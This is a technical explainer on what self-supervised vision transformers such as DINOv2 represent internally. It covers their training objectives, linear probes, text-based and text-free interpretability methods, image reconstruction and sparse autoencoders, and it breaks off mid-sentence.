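# What self-supervised vision transformers such as DINOv2 represent internally

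## How a self-supervised vision transformer works

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and updates the vectors through layers of attention and feedforward computation. A self-supervised vision transformer learns from images alone, without the labels (such as "beagle") or web captions used to train most image networks. It is trained mainly to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. The best-known models of this kind are DINO (2021), DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 (2025), from Meta's AI researchers and their collaborators. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also use a training term from iBOT, a related method from ByteDance and several universities.

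People mostly use DINOv2 without retraining it. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) froze the network and added simple linear layers on top of its outputs. Their classification scores were close to those of the best open models trained with captions, and their segmentation and depth scores were clearly better. The outputs must therefore contain some information about category, outline and distance, although no term in the training objective explicitly targets any of these.

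### From pixels to 261 vectors

DINOv2-B, the "base" size of the family, divides a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. Each patch holds 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours). A learned linear map turns these into 768 numbers, and the network then adds a position embedding, which is a learned vector for that patch's place in the grid. The result is called a patch token. Without the position embedding, attention would treat a patch the same way wherever it was in the image.

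The sequence also includes a CLS token and four register tokens, none of which belongs to a patch. The CLS token summarises the image. Its name is short for "class" and comes from supervised networks, where the token fed a classifier. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DINO, kept the name but noted that the token has no label attached to it in that model. The register tokens have no training target of their own. Researchers added them because some background patches had developed abnormally long vectors. The first release of DINOv2 had no registers, so studies of that version deal with 257 tokens.

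With registers, the model produces 256 + 1 + 4 = 261 tokens of 768 numbers each. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this array in DINOv2. The array contains about 200,000 numbers, compared with about 150,000 in the photograph. The architecture therefore doesn't force the network to discard information, and any information lost between pixels and features is lost because of training.

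The array passes through 12 layers. (An architecture table in the DINOv2 paper gives the base model 18, apparently a slip: the same paper treats layer 12 as its last, and 12 is the standard depth for this size.)

### The residual stream and the attention head

Each token has a running vector, its residual stream, that lasts from the first layer to the last. A layer does not overwrite this vector. It adds to it twice, once from an attention block and once from a feedforward block. Write $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ for the same vector after layer normalisation, a rescaling that keeps the numbers in a steady range. One layer then does this:

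$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{12} \text{head}_h(i), \qquad\text{then}\qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \text{FFN}(\hat{x}_i)$$

DINOv2 also multiplies what each block adds by learned scaling factors, but this doesn't affect the argument. The feedforward block (FFN) processes each token separately. Only the attention heads move information between tokens, and DINOv2-B has 12 of them in each layer, 144 in all.

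Each attention head and feedforward layer adds its output to a token's vector, so the final vector is the sum of its starting value, 144 head outputs and 12 feedforward outputs. It is therefore meaningful to ask how much one head contributed to a given property, but the answer is not simple because each head computes its output from vectors that earlier blocks have already changed.

Inside a head, three learned matrices turn every token into three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query $q_i = W_Q\hat{x}_i$, a key $k_i = W_K\hat{x}_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V\hat{x}_i$. The head then computes

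$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{261}\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{64}\right)}, \qquad \text{head}(i) = W_O \sum_{j=1}^{261} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The number $a_{ij}$ measures how much token $j$ contributes to the head's output for token $i$. For each token $i$, the 261 weights are positive and sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of value vectors (a convex mixture, as Fel and colleagues put it). The output matrix $W_O$ then maps that average back up to 768 numbers, which are added to the stream.

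In each attention head, the queries and keys determine which patches a token reads from, while the values and output matrix determine what is copied from them. Suppose a patch on a dog's ear has a query that matches the keys of other dog patches. The attention map will have high weights over the dog, but it doesn't show what the head copies to the ear, because the only head weights it depends on are $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The copied information depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$, and could be fur colour, position, or almost nothing if the value vectors there are short. Everything copied passes through 64 numbers, so one head can transmit at most a 64-dimensional projection of a 768-dimensional token.

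"The features of layer 9" is ambiguous because it could refer to the layer's queries, keys, values or tokens. In *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026) cluster these four kinds of vector separately at every layer and get different segmentations of the same images, so a finding about keys may not hold for tokens.

### How the training works

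Ordinary distillation trains a small network, the student, to copy the outputs of a large one, the teacher. DINO starts without a teacher and builds one from the student, which is why the method is called "self-distillation". Caron and colleagues describe a training step roughly as follows.

The program takes one image and makes several distorted views of it, with random crops, colour changes and blur. Two are global views that cover more than half of the image. The others are small local crops. The student processes all of them, the teacher only the global ones. Both networks end in a small extra network, the head (no relation to attention heads), which takes the CLS token and returns a long list of scores. Each score measures the match between the image and one learned vector, a prototype. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $p_t$ for the teacher and $p_s$ for the student, and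 the student's loss is the cross-entropy between them on different views:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum p_t \log p_s$$

For example, the teacher might receive an image crop showing most of a dog while the student receives a crop showing one ear. The student can lower its loss only if its CLS token for the ear matches the same unlabeled prototypes as the teacher's CLS token for the dog.

Gradients update only the student's weights. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1 over training. When Caron and colleagues copied the student's weights directly into the teacher instead, training failed to converge. With the average, the teacher outperformed the student throughout training, so its outputs were useful targets for the student.

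If both networks gave the same output for every image, they would agree perfectly but the features would be useless. This is called collapse, and it can take two forms: one prototype always gets the highest probability, or all prototypes always get equal probability. DINO prevents the first by centering, which subtracts from the teacher's scores their running mean over recent batches, so that no prototype dominates for long. Centering alone pushes the output towards equal probabilities, so DINO roughly offsets it with sharpening, which divides the teacher's scores by a small temperature (0.04 to 0.07, against 0.1 for the student) before the softmax. DINOv2 replaces centering with the Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure, which rescales the teacher's outputs across a whole batch so that the prototypes share the images about equally.

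### What iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3 add

DINO's loss looks at the CLS token and nothing else. Patch tokens matter to it only as material from which the CLS token reads, and after the last attention block nothing reads them at all, so no part of the loss depends on a patch token's final vector. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *iBOT*, gave the patches a target of their own. They hide some patches from the student by putting a learned mask token in their place, while the teacher gets the whole view. At each hidden position the student must predict the teacher's distribution over prototypes:

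$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} = -\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} p_{t,i} \log p_{s,i}$$

The patch-level loss trains the student network to predict the teacher network's output for a patch, which is more abstract than the patch's pixels.

The patch-level loss teaches very little on its own. Zhou and colleagues trained a small ViT with both losses and reached 74.2% on ImageNet, the standard 1,000-class test, using a linear classifier on frozen features. The image-level loss alone gave 72.5%, and the patch-level loss alone gave 29.8%. Without the image-level loss, the teacher learns nothing about content, so its patch outputs are not useful targets for prediction. Adding the patch-level loss to the image-level loss mainly improves the patch features. When they classified images from the single patch that the CLS token attended to most, iBOT, which uses both losses, beat DINO, which uses only the image-level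 loss, by 17.9 percentage points. The gap was less than one point when they used the CLS token itself.

DINOv2 combines both losses at a larger scale and changes some details. In iBOT one head with 8,192 prototypes served the CLS token and the patches together. Oquab and colleagues found that at scale separate heads do better, and gave each about 128,000 prototypes, though in their own ablation the separation moved accuracy by only a few tenths of a point. The regulariser they added, KoLeo, had a more visible effect. For $n$ CLS tokens in a batch it is

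$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from token $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The logarithm punishes very small distances hard, so the features spread out. Finding pictures of the same Oxford landmark improved from 55.6 to 63.9 (mean average precision) with this term, while classification and segmentation hardly moved. Removing the patch-level loss had a different signature. It cost about three points on segmentation and half a point on classification.

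Oquab and colleagues used this full procedure to train a giant model, ViT-g. They then distilled it into the smaller models, including DINOv2-B, using ViT-g as a frozen teacher and no masking. A peculiarity of DINOv2-B may therefore come from ViT-g, which has 40 layers.

DINOv3 continues the scaling and repairs a fault that scaling exposed. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, saw classification improve steadily over a long run while segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps. The patch tokens were drifting towards the CLS token and losing their local character. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, uses the matrix of dot products between all pairs of patches in an image. With $X_S$ for the student's normalised patch features and $X_G$ for those of an earlier, better-behaved copy of the teacher, the extra loss is

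$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \right\rVert_F^2$$

DINOv3 introduced its Gram anchoring loss only after a million training steps, and it still improved segmentation within the next 10,000. The loss directly preserves the similarities between patches, but it doesn't preserve any particular direction in feature space, because rotating the entire space would leave the loss unchanged.

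| | DINO | iBOT | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ViT (parameters) | 85 million | 307 million | 1.1 billion | 6.7 billion |
| Patch side in pixels | 8 or 16 | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Training images | 1.3 million | 1.3 or 14 million | 142 million | 1,689 million, plus smaller sets |
| Losses | image-level | image-level, patch-level | the same, plus KoLeo | the same, plus Gram anchoring |
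| Prototypes | one head | 8,192, shared | 128,000 per head | 256,000 (image), 96,000 (patch) |

### What the objective leaves out

None of these losses uses class names or captions, or requires output that a person can read. The closest thing to a vocabulary is the list of prototypes, which are identified only by number, and nothing would make a second training run from a different random start number them the same way. Zhou and colleagues collected the patches that scored highest on individual entries of iBOT's output and found headlights under one, dogs' ears under another, and striped or curly surfaces under others. People supplied these labels by looking at the pictures. Sorting by prototypes also gives some reason to suspect that concepts occupy regions of the feature space and not just directions. In ordinary use the prototypes are unavailable, since users discard the heads and keep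 the 261 vectors.

DINOv2 was trained without labels, but human categories influenced the choice of images, which somewhat qualifies the phrase "without supervision." Oquab and colleagues started from existing research datasets and searched 1.2 billion web images for visually similar ones, without using text or metadata. Those datasets reflect human decisions about what is worth collecting. By the paper's count, about 112 million of the 142 million training images either belong to ImageNet or were added because they resembled ImageNet pictures. Another million images were added for each of several segmentation and depth datasets, including some that the paper later uses as tests, though the researchers removed near-duplicates of the test images. When they trained on random web images instead, ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.8% to 83.3%, but segmentation on ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes,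 improved slightly, so the selection does not explain all of the model's performance.

### Linear probes, and what they cannot show

The model's output is not human-readable, so researchers usually study it with a linear probe. They freeze the network, take a feature vector $z$, and use labelled examples to fit a linear model $\hat{y} = Wz + b$ that predicts some property. The probe can do little computation of its own, so if it succeeds, the features must already encode the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

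For ImageNet, Oquab and colleagues trained the probe on the CLS token, with or without the average of the patch tokens, from either the last layer or the last four. Combined with 13 learning rates, this gave 52 variants. They reported the one with the highest validation accuracy, a common practice that slightly inflates the result. DINOv2-B scored 84.5% and ViT-g 86.5%. For segmentation, the probe classifies each patch token separately.

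Keeping the features frozen is essential because fine-tuning scores are a poor guide to what the features contained beforehand. The small iBOT variant that scored 29.8% with a linear probe reached 79.4% after Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights, while a network of the same size trained with labels from random weights reached 79.9%.

A good probe score also doesn't show how prominent the property is. MAE, a model trained to fill in missing pixels, gets 76.6% on ImageNet with a linear probe but only 49.4% with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the stored images closest to it. DINOv2-B gets 84.5% and 82.1%. Classes are linearly readable in both models, but they largely determine which images lie close together only in DINOv2.

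The more serious limit is that the network may not use a property that a probe can decode. A probe at layer 6 might accurately recover the camera's height above the ground even if layers 7 to 12 make no use of it. The information could be left over from the pixels, or a by-product of something else that the network does use. A probe for boats may actually be detecting water. Probes show only a correlation between a property and a pattern of activation in the test images.

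Testing whether the network uses the pattern requires changing it and running the rest of the computation. If a probe has found the unit direction $w$, one can replace $x$ with $x - (x \cdot w)\,w$, which removes the component along $w$ and leaves everything orthogonal to it unchanged. Another option is to swap in the value from a different image. If the later features change far more than they do after removing a component of similar size along a random direction, that is evidence that the pattern had a causal role. It is not conclusive, because the edited vector may be unlike anything the later layers received in training. If nothing changes, the network may not use the pattern, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

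Choosing what to measure after the intervention is also awkward with DINOv2. A classifier outputs a predicted class and a language model predicts the next word, but DINOv2 outputs 261 vectors. An experimenter can report how far those vectors moved, which is hard to interpret, or attach a probe and report how its prediction changed. The change in prediction is easier to understand, but it measures the effect on a task the experimenter added. If the intervention is at the last layer, no later part of DINOv2 processes the change, so the result can only show what the probe uses.

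## Why methods that need a text encoder fall short

Researchers who study CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, can find out what a vector means by comparing it with sentences. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder (often a ViT) and a text encoder. Training pulls the vector of a photograph towards the vector of its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch. Both encoders therefore write into one shared space, and the cosine similarity

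$$\text{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

measures how well sentence $t$ fits image $I$. To classify a photograph, a user encodes one sentence per class, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and picks the closest. This is zero-shot classification, because it needs no labelled images.

DINOv2 has an image encoder but no text encoder. Several well-known results about the roles of attention heads come from CLIP, so it matters which parts of the method also apply to DINOv2.

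### How sentences label CLIP's heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, start from the sum in the residual stream. CLIP's image vector is a linear projection $P$ of the final CLS token. Leaving aside layer normalisation, head $h$ in layer $l$ therefore contributes

$$c_{l,h} = P\,W_O \sum_{j} a_{0j}\, v_j$$

where token 0 is the CLS token. Each contribution lies in the same space as the whole image vector, so its dot product with a sentence's vector is meaningful too.

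Mean ablation tests whether a contribution matters by replacing it with its average over many images. Ablating every feedforward block of CLIP's ViT-L at once lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Ablating all the attention layers before the last four also made little difference, which left the 64 heads in those last four layers to explain.

For each head, an algorithm called TEXTSPAN searches a pool of 3,498 sentences, written by ChatGPT:

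1. Collect the head's contribution for many images.
2. Take the dot product of every sentence vector with every contribution, and find the sentence whose dot products vary most across the images.
3. Keep that sentence, subtract its direction from the contributions and from the remaining sentences, and repeat.

The search resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, but each direction must correspond to a sentence. The first sentences for one head were about arches, triangles and ovals. Sentences for other heads were about colours, letters of the alphabet, or numbers of people.

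Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's output that 60 sentences could express, averaged out everything else in the model, and still got 72.77% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each head in this model can write into only 64 dimensions, and almost any 60 directions would nearly fill them. The stronger evidence is that the sentences beat both single common words and random directions at every basis size tested, from 10 upwards.

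The best evidence for the labels comes from an experiment on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where classifiers tend to rely on the background. When Gandelsman and colleagues ablated the heads whose labels described places, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Ablating ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five tries. In the larger ViT-H, ablating the place heads raised accuracy much less, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

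The method has limits even in CLIP. It covers only what a head writes directly to the output and ignores the head's effect on later layers. Some heads have no clear theme, which is unsurprising if CLIP learns far more concepts than it has heads, as *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) argues. The sentences matched to heads can also be ambiguous. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye et al., 2026) studies how CLIP classifies a photograph of a cat as a goose when someone has written "Goose" on it. A head that matches the sentence "a goose" may therefore be responding to the bird or to the written word.

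### The step that fails

Most of this procedure works on DINOv2, where an experimenter can collect or ablate head contributions in the same way. Step 2 fails because there are no sentence vectors to compare the contributions with.

Comparing DINOv2's output with CLIP's sentence vectors doesn't help. DINOv2-B's output and the shared space of CLIP's ViT-L both have 768 dimensions, so the dot products can be computed, but they would be meaningless. Nothing in DINOv2's training ties a direction in its output space to a word. If all its output vectors were rotated in the same way and the first weights of the projection head were adjusted to compensate, every prototype score and the training loss would stay the same. In CLIP, rotating the image vectors alone would ruin their match with the captions.

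Captions are also a poor match for DINOv2's patch tokens, because they describe whole photographs and rarely a single square of 14 by 14 pixels. TEXTSPAN explains the CLS token, but in DINOv2 the patch tokens have their own training loss and account for much of the model's usefulness.

Researchers can still use words to analyze DINOv2, with different degrees of dependence on text. The dependence is strongest in CLIP, which trains its image and text encoders together. It is weaker when researchers fit a map between DINOv2 and a text encoder after both are trained. It is weakest when they leave DINOv2's vectors unchanged and use a separate model to caption the images that activate a feature.

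### Fitting a map afterwards

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, passed ImageNet pictures through an image-only network $f$ and through CLIP's image encoder, then fitted one affine map from the first set of vectors to the second:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left\lVert W f(x) + b - M_{\text{image}}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

The fit uses no text, but afterwards the mapped vectors lie in CLIP's space, where a user can compare them with any sentence. The technique is still in use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same map to explain classifiers, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) fits maps in both directions. The second paper also notes that CLIP's image vectors and sentence vectors occupy separate cones of the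 shared space, so even a perfect map to CLIP's image vectors would leave a gap between a picture and its description.

Moayeri's map handles only the final vector. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the idea to individual heads in several models, including DINO and DINOv2. They split the final vector into contributions $c_i$ and gave each its own linear map $f_i$, training the maps together so that their sum points in the same direction as CLIP's vector:

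$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\left(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\ z_{\text{CLIP}}\right)\right] + \lambda \sum_i \left\lVert f_i^{\top} f_i - I\right\rVert_F$$

The second term pushes each map towards a rotation. If a head's output mostly encodes shape and only a little texture, shape should still outweigh texture after mapping. The paper proves that preserving the order of vector lengths, both within and between heads, requires every map to be a rotation or reflection, up to one common scale.

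They tested the labels on DeiT, a ViT trained on ImageNet classes, because its classifier contains a vector for each class in DeiT's own space. Running TEXTSPAN with those vectors gives reference labels that don't depend on CLIP. On average, only 18.5% of the ten labels per component matched the reference. The match rate fell to 15.5% without the rotation term and to 8% with a single shared map. Random lists drawn from 1,000 classes would match about 1% of the time, so the maps carry real information, and the exact-match score gives no credit for near misses. But the labels would often mislead a reader. For one component, nearly all ten reference labels concerned interiors, such as wardrobe, desk and bathtub. The best map recovered three of them, but also gave snorkel, red wolf, Norwich terrier and a type of mushroom.

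DINOv2 has no classifier of its own, so the same check is impossible. Balasubramanian and colleagues instead ranked its components by how much each contributes to a property, and compared this with a ranking by how well each component's mapped output reproduces CLIP's similarity scores. The rank correlation was 0.875 for animals and 0.857 for location, but only 0.597 for pattern and 0.510 for shape. These numbers measure consistency with CLIP, since both rankings use the fitted maps and CLIP's sentences. According to their appendix, they fitted the maps on ImageNet's validation images, the same set they used for scoring.

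"Location" here means a kind of place, such as a beach or a forest. None of the chosen properties concerns where something lies in the frame or how far it is from the camera. The analysis of DINOv2 covers just 65 components, which works out to the 60 heads and 5 feedforward blocks of the last five layers. Everything before those layers is merged into one vector.

### Training a text encoder for DINOv2

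Another approach is to keep DINOv2 frozen and train a text encoder to match it. Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) did this in *DINOv2 Meets Text*, training the encoder from scratch on image-caption pairs drawn from a pool of 2.3 billion. A basic version of their model, dino.txt, matched captions to the CLS token. It reached 78.8% on ImageNet without labelled examples but did badly at segmentation, scoring 8.3 on ADE20K in mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. Adding the average of the patch tokens to the image vector raised this score to 18.2.

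The final recipe scored 81.4% on ImageNet and 20.6 on ADE20K, compared with 12.7 on ADE20K for the best general CLIP-style model tested. It also adds two trainable transformer blocks on top of DINOv2. These barely changed classification, but they raised the rate of finding the right image for a caption from 35.1% to 42.1%. Although this helps with search, it makes interpretation harder because the captions now describe the output of the new blocks. The new blocks may have computed a property that a caption matches, even if DINOv2 doesn't represent it in that form.

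When Jose and colleagues supplied the true outlines of every region, so that the model only had to name them, it still scored just 38.9 on ADE20K. They attribute the remaining gap to misalignment between image and text. In one bathroom photograph the model named a wall "shower", so the patch vector probably contained information about its surroundings. Some errors come from the vocabulary. "People" appears in captions more often than "person", and choosing better class names raised scores by up to 2.1 points. Their text encoder also averaged 4.2% worse than CLIP's on language-only tests. When a word fails to match a patch, the cause may be the patch, the word or the text encoder. *dinov3.seg* (2026) builds on a DINOv3 version of the same recipe, which also keeps the image model frozen.

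### A head that writes position

A small example shows how a map can fit well and still hide most of what a model represents. Suppose an image vector has three parts, for object, position and depth, and that for a photograph of a bird high in the frame it is $z = (2, 3, 1)$. Three heads produced it, one writing each part:

$$(2,0,0) + (0,3,0) + (0,0,1) = (2,3,1)$$

Suppose also that CLIP represents only how bird-like the image is, and gives this one a score of 2. The map $W = (1, 0, 0)$ predicts that score exactly. It maps the three heads' vectors to 2, 0 and 0, so the position head gets no label, even though its vector is the longest. The map keeps only 4 of the 14 units of squared length in $z$, and we can't detect this loss from the fit, which is perfect.

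The position head can also get a false label. If birds tend to appear near the top of the training photographs, and the object part is a slightly noisy predictor of CLIP's score, least squares will give position some weight. If the map becomes $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$, the position head's output maps to 0.3 in the bird direction. TEXTSPAN picks the sentence that explains the most variance, however small that variance is, so it labels the head "a bird".

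Balasubramanian's rotation term makes the method less likely to leave a component unlabeled and more likely to label it falsely. A rotation preserves length, so it can't shrink the position head's output to zero. An output vector of length 3 still has length 3 in CLIP's space, where it lies close to sentences about something other than position.

Real maps probably lose less than this one, since CLIP's image vectors may contain some information about layout and distance. But some loss is certain when CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than DINOv2's. Moayeri used CLIP's ViT-B/16, whose shared space has 512 dimensions, so any linear map into it from DINOv2-B's 768-dimensional space must send at least 256 dimensions to zero.

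### What fitted maps do well

For objects, though, fitted maps work surprisingly well. Moayeri and colleagues applied theirs to networks of about 25 million parameters trained only on ImageNet. The mapped networks could classify pictures into broad groups, such as insects and carnivores, without having been trained on those groups. On a few tasks, especially colour recognition, they beat the CLIP model whose text encoder they used. One of the networks was a convolutional network trained with DINO's self-supervised method. The classes it placed closest to "in a tree" were ones that often appear in trees.

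As with a linear probe, a success like this is good evidence that the features already contained the category. The dino.txt result is similar evidence for DINOv2. It reached 81.4% on ImageNet after 19 hours of training on 128 GPUs, while a CLIP model trained from scratch on the same data reached 79.0% after 110 hours.

Most users also want words. Someone searching a photo archive types "beach", and an engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on backgrounds needs to find the heads that respond to backgrounds. Balasubramanian and colleagues used their maps for this purpose on the Waterbirds dataset. Ablating ten components linked to location raised DINO's worst-group accuracy from 80.0% to 91.1%. DINOv2 had little room to improve and rose from 96.7% to 97.8%. They report no comparison with ablating random components, but the improvement suggests that the labels identify something the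 models use.

We can place some trust in a label that passes an intervention like this, but we can infer very little about DINOv2 from the absence of a label. This limitation matters most for position, depth and fine shape, which captions rarely describe.

### Captions from a separate model

Captioning a feature does not require mapping it into a text space. The feature can be a direction, the output of a head, or an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. A researcher collects the images or patches on which it is most active and asks a vision-language model what they have in common. CLIP's space no longer limits what researchers can find, and a caption can describe a feature such as "the left edge of an object" if the captioning model recognizes it.

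A captioning model can describe only what it detects in the example images. It may label a feature "cars" when the feature is active on the shadows under parked cars. Highlighting the active patches helps, but captioning models learn from human descriptions, which tend to name objects. The images that activate a feature most strongly may also be unrepresentative of its usual activity. Researchers therefore score captions by how well they predict the feature's activity on new images. A person can also check a caption against the example images and correct it.

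### Methods that need no text

Those example images are useful without any caption. For a given head, one can take the dot product of its contributions to two images and retrieve the images that score highest. Gandelsman and colleagues did this in CLIP. From the same starting picture, a colour head retrieved images with similar colours and a counting head retrieved images with the same number of objects. The calculation doesn't use the text encoder, so it works unchanged in DINOv2. Balasubramanian and colleagues similarly retrieved images in the models' own spaces. Starting from a leopard-print handbag, the "pattern" components retrieved leopards and the "fabric" components retrieved other glossy bags. They conclude that the specialisation belongs to the models and isn't an artefact of the maps. That seems right for the examples they show, although they used the maps to choose the components.

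Linear probes can test for anything measurable. For example, we know a patch's row and column in the grid exactly, and a depth sensor gives its distance in metres. In the three-part example, a probe for height in the frame would learn the weights $(0, 1, 0)$, which identify the position head.

Statistical decomposition looks for directions without a predefined set of concepts. TEXTSPAN becomes ordinary PCA if its directions no longer have to match sentences, and sparse autoencoders go further by learning a large dictionary of directions. These methods can find features that no word describes or that have no counterpart in CLIP, but the directions they return are unlabeled, so someone still has to interpret them.

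Liu and colleagues use an even simpler source of directions: they draw them at random. They wanted to find the heads in CLIP that read words written in images. For a random direction $u$ in a head's output space, let $V_j = \langle v_j, u\rangle$ be how much of it patch $j$ carries and $F_i = \sum_j a_{ij}V_j$ how much the head delivers to token $i$. The effect of slightly raising the attention score $s_{ij}$ between them is

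$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\left(V_j - F_i\right)$$

A patch scores highly if the head already attends to it and its component along the direction is larger than that of the head's weighted average. The researchers had added the words themselves, so they knew which patches should score highly and could pick out the heads whose maps matched. Working inside a single head makes this feasible, because a random direction is more likely to align with a concept in 64 dimensions than in 768.

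They then forced the CLS token in those heads to attend only to itself, and CLIP became substantially better at classifying objects with misleading words on them. Although the experiment used CLIP, neither the search nor the intervention requires sentence vectors. The same design on DINOv2 would need a region whose content the experimenter controls and a probe to measure the effect.

### Rebuilding the image from its features

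Another text-free method is to train a network to turn features back into pixels and check which parts of the image it can recover. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) freezes an image encoder and trains a reconstructor on its final patch vectors. The reconstructor has four transformer blocks followed by layers that restore the resolution, and is trained to minimise squared pixel error on 115,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. The method first scales every patch vector to length one, so it can't detect anything that a model stores in the length of its vectors.

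The main comparison is between SigLIP and SigLIP2, two relatives of CLIP with the same architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match images with text. SigLIP2's training added captioning, self-distillation and the prediction of masked parts, and the last two are close to DINOv2's objectives. Images rebuilt from SigLIP2's features were closer to the originals at all four resolutions tested (p < 0.01). This fits the idea that image-based objectives preserve more visual detail, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because SigLIP2 was also trained on captioning and on a multilingual version of the data.

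Allakhverdov and colleagues cover DINOv2 only in an appendix, where they compare it with other well-known encoders. They conclude that higher resolution and vision-based training both improve reconstructions. These effects are hard to separate for DINOv2 because it received images of 518 by 518 pixels and produced 1,369 patch vectors, while the CLIP models received images of 224 by 224 pixels and produced 196.

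The scoring also relies on encoders trained with text. It measures the cosine similarity between CLIP or SigLIP2 embeddings of the reconstruction and the original, so two images that differ only in ways these encoders capture poorly will score as similar. Pixel error or a depth estimate would be a safer measure for questions about position or depth in DINOv2.

The more original experiments edit the features before rebuilding the image. Allakhverdov and colleagues took 1,024 photographs, swapped the red and blue channels in each, and compared SigLIP2's patch vectors before and after. They looked for one matrix $Q$ that turns the first set into the second, requiring it to preserve lengths and to undo itself when applied twice, as a colour swap does:

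$$f^{*} = Qf, \qquad Q^{\top}Q = I, \qquad QQ = I$$

When $Q$ was applied to the features of new photographs, the reconstructions were almost identical to those from images with swapped pixels. A similar matrix, without the length constraint, dimmed the blue channel, and applying it repeatedly removed the channel. Another matrix turned features of black-and-white photographs into features of coloured ones. It worked well for skin, grass and sky, whose colours are predictable.

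These experiments identify a colour transformation inside the model without naming any colours. The researchers fitted $Q$ without using the reconstructor, so the reconstructor is less likely to have created the effect. But they ran the edits on SigLIP2, and DINOv2 may behave differently. DINOv2's image-level loss rewards matching outputs for views with altered colours, which discourages encoding colour in the CLS token, though not necessarily in the patch tokens.

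A reconstructor is also a kind of probe, and a more powerful one than a linear layer. If it reproduces a detail correctly, the features probably contained that detail, but the reconstructor may have filled it in from patterns in its training data, such as grass being green in COCO images. If a detail is missing, either the encoder discarded it or the reconstructor failed to learn how to extract it. A good reconstruction, like a good probe score, also doesn't show whether any later layer or task uses the information. Allakhverdov and colleagues acknowledge that edited features may fall outside the range the reconstructor was trained on, where its output can be implausible.

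## Sparse features found in DINOv2

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a text-free method, rewrite each token as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Several groups have trained SAEs on DINOv2 and found features for objects, outlines and perspective lines, along with some that are hard to describe in ordinary words.

### Neurons, directions and sparse features

Here, a neuron is one of the 768 numbers in a token's vector. A direction is any vector $d$ of length one in the same space, and the dot product $x \cdot d$ measures how far token $x$ extends along it. Each neuron corresponds to the direction with a 1 in its position and zeros elsewhere. A sparse feature is an entry in an SAE's dictionary, with a direction and an activation on each token. This activation is exactly zero on most tokens, whereas the dot product with a given direction is almost never exactly zero.

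Single neurons often respond to unrelated things because a model can represent more properties than it has neurons. Suppose a model has two neurons and uses three directions:

$$d_{\text{ear}} = (0.8,\ 0.6), \qquad d_{\text{headlight}} = (0.8,\ -0.6), \qquad d_{\text{grass}} = (-1,\ 0)$$

The first neuron has the value 0.8 for both a dog's ear and a headlight, so its highest-scoring patches would be a mix of dogs and cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The model still distinguishes ears from headlights, because the second neuron is positive for one and negative for the other, but neither neuron alone corresponds to "ear".

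*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared neurons with SAE features in a study covering DINOv2, CLIP and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. For each layer, raters looked at 640 neurons and features in random order, without knowing which were which, and judged whether each had a recognisable meaning. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated the features clearly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer.

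Features in DINOv2 also don't correspond to individual neurons. Fel and colleagues measured this with the Hoyer score, which is 1 for a direction that uses a single neuron and 0 for one spread evenly over all of them. Random directions score about 0.2. The entries in their dictionary scored only slightly higher, so each combines many neurons.

### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, activations are sparse sums of many nearly orthogonal directions, each standing for one concept. Formally, there is a dictionary of directions $d_1, \dots, d_c$ such that every activation $a$ with $d$ dimensions can be written as

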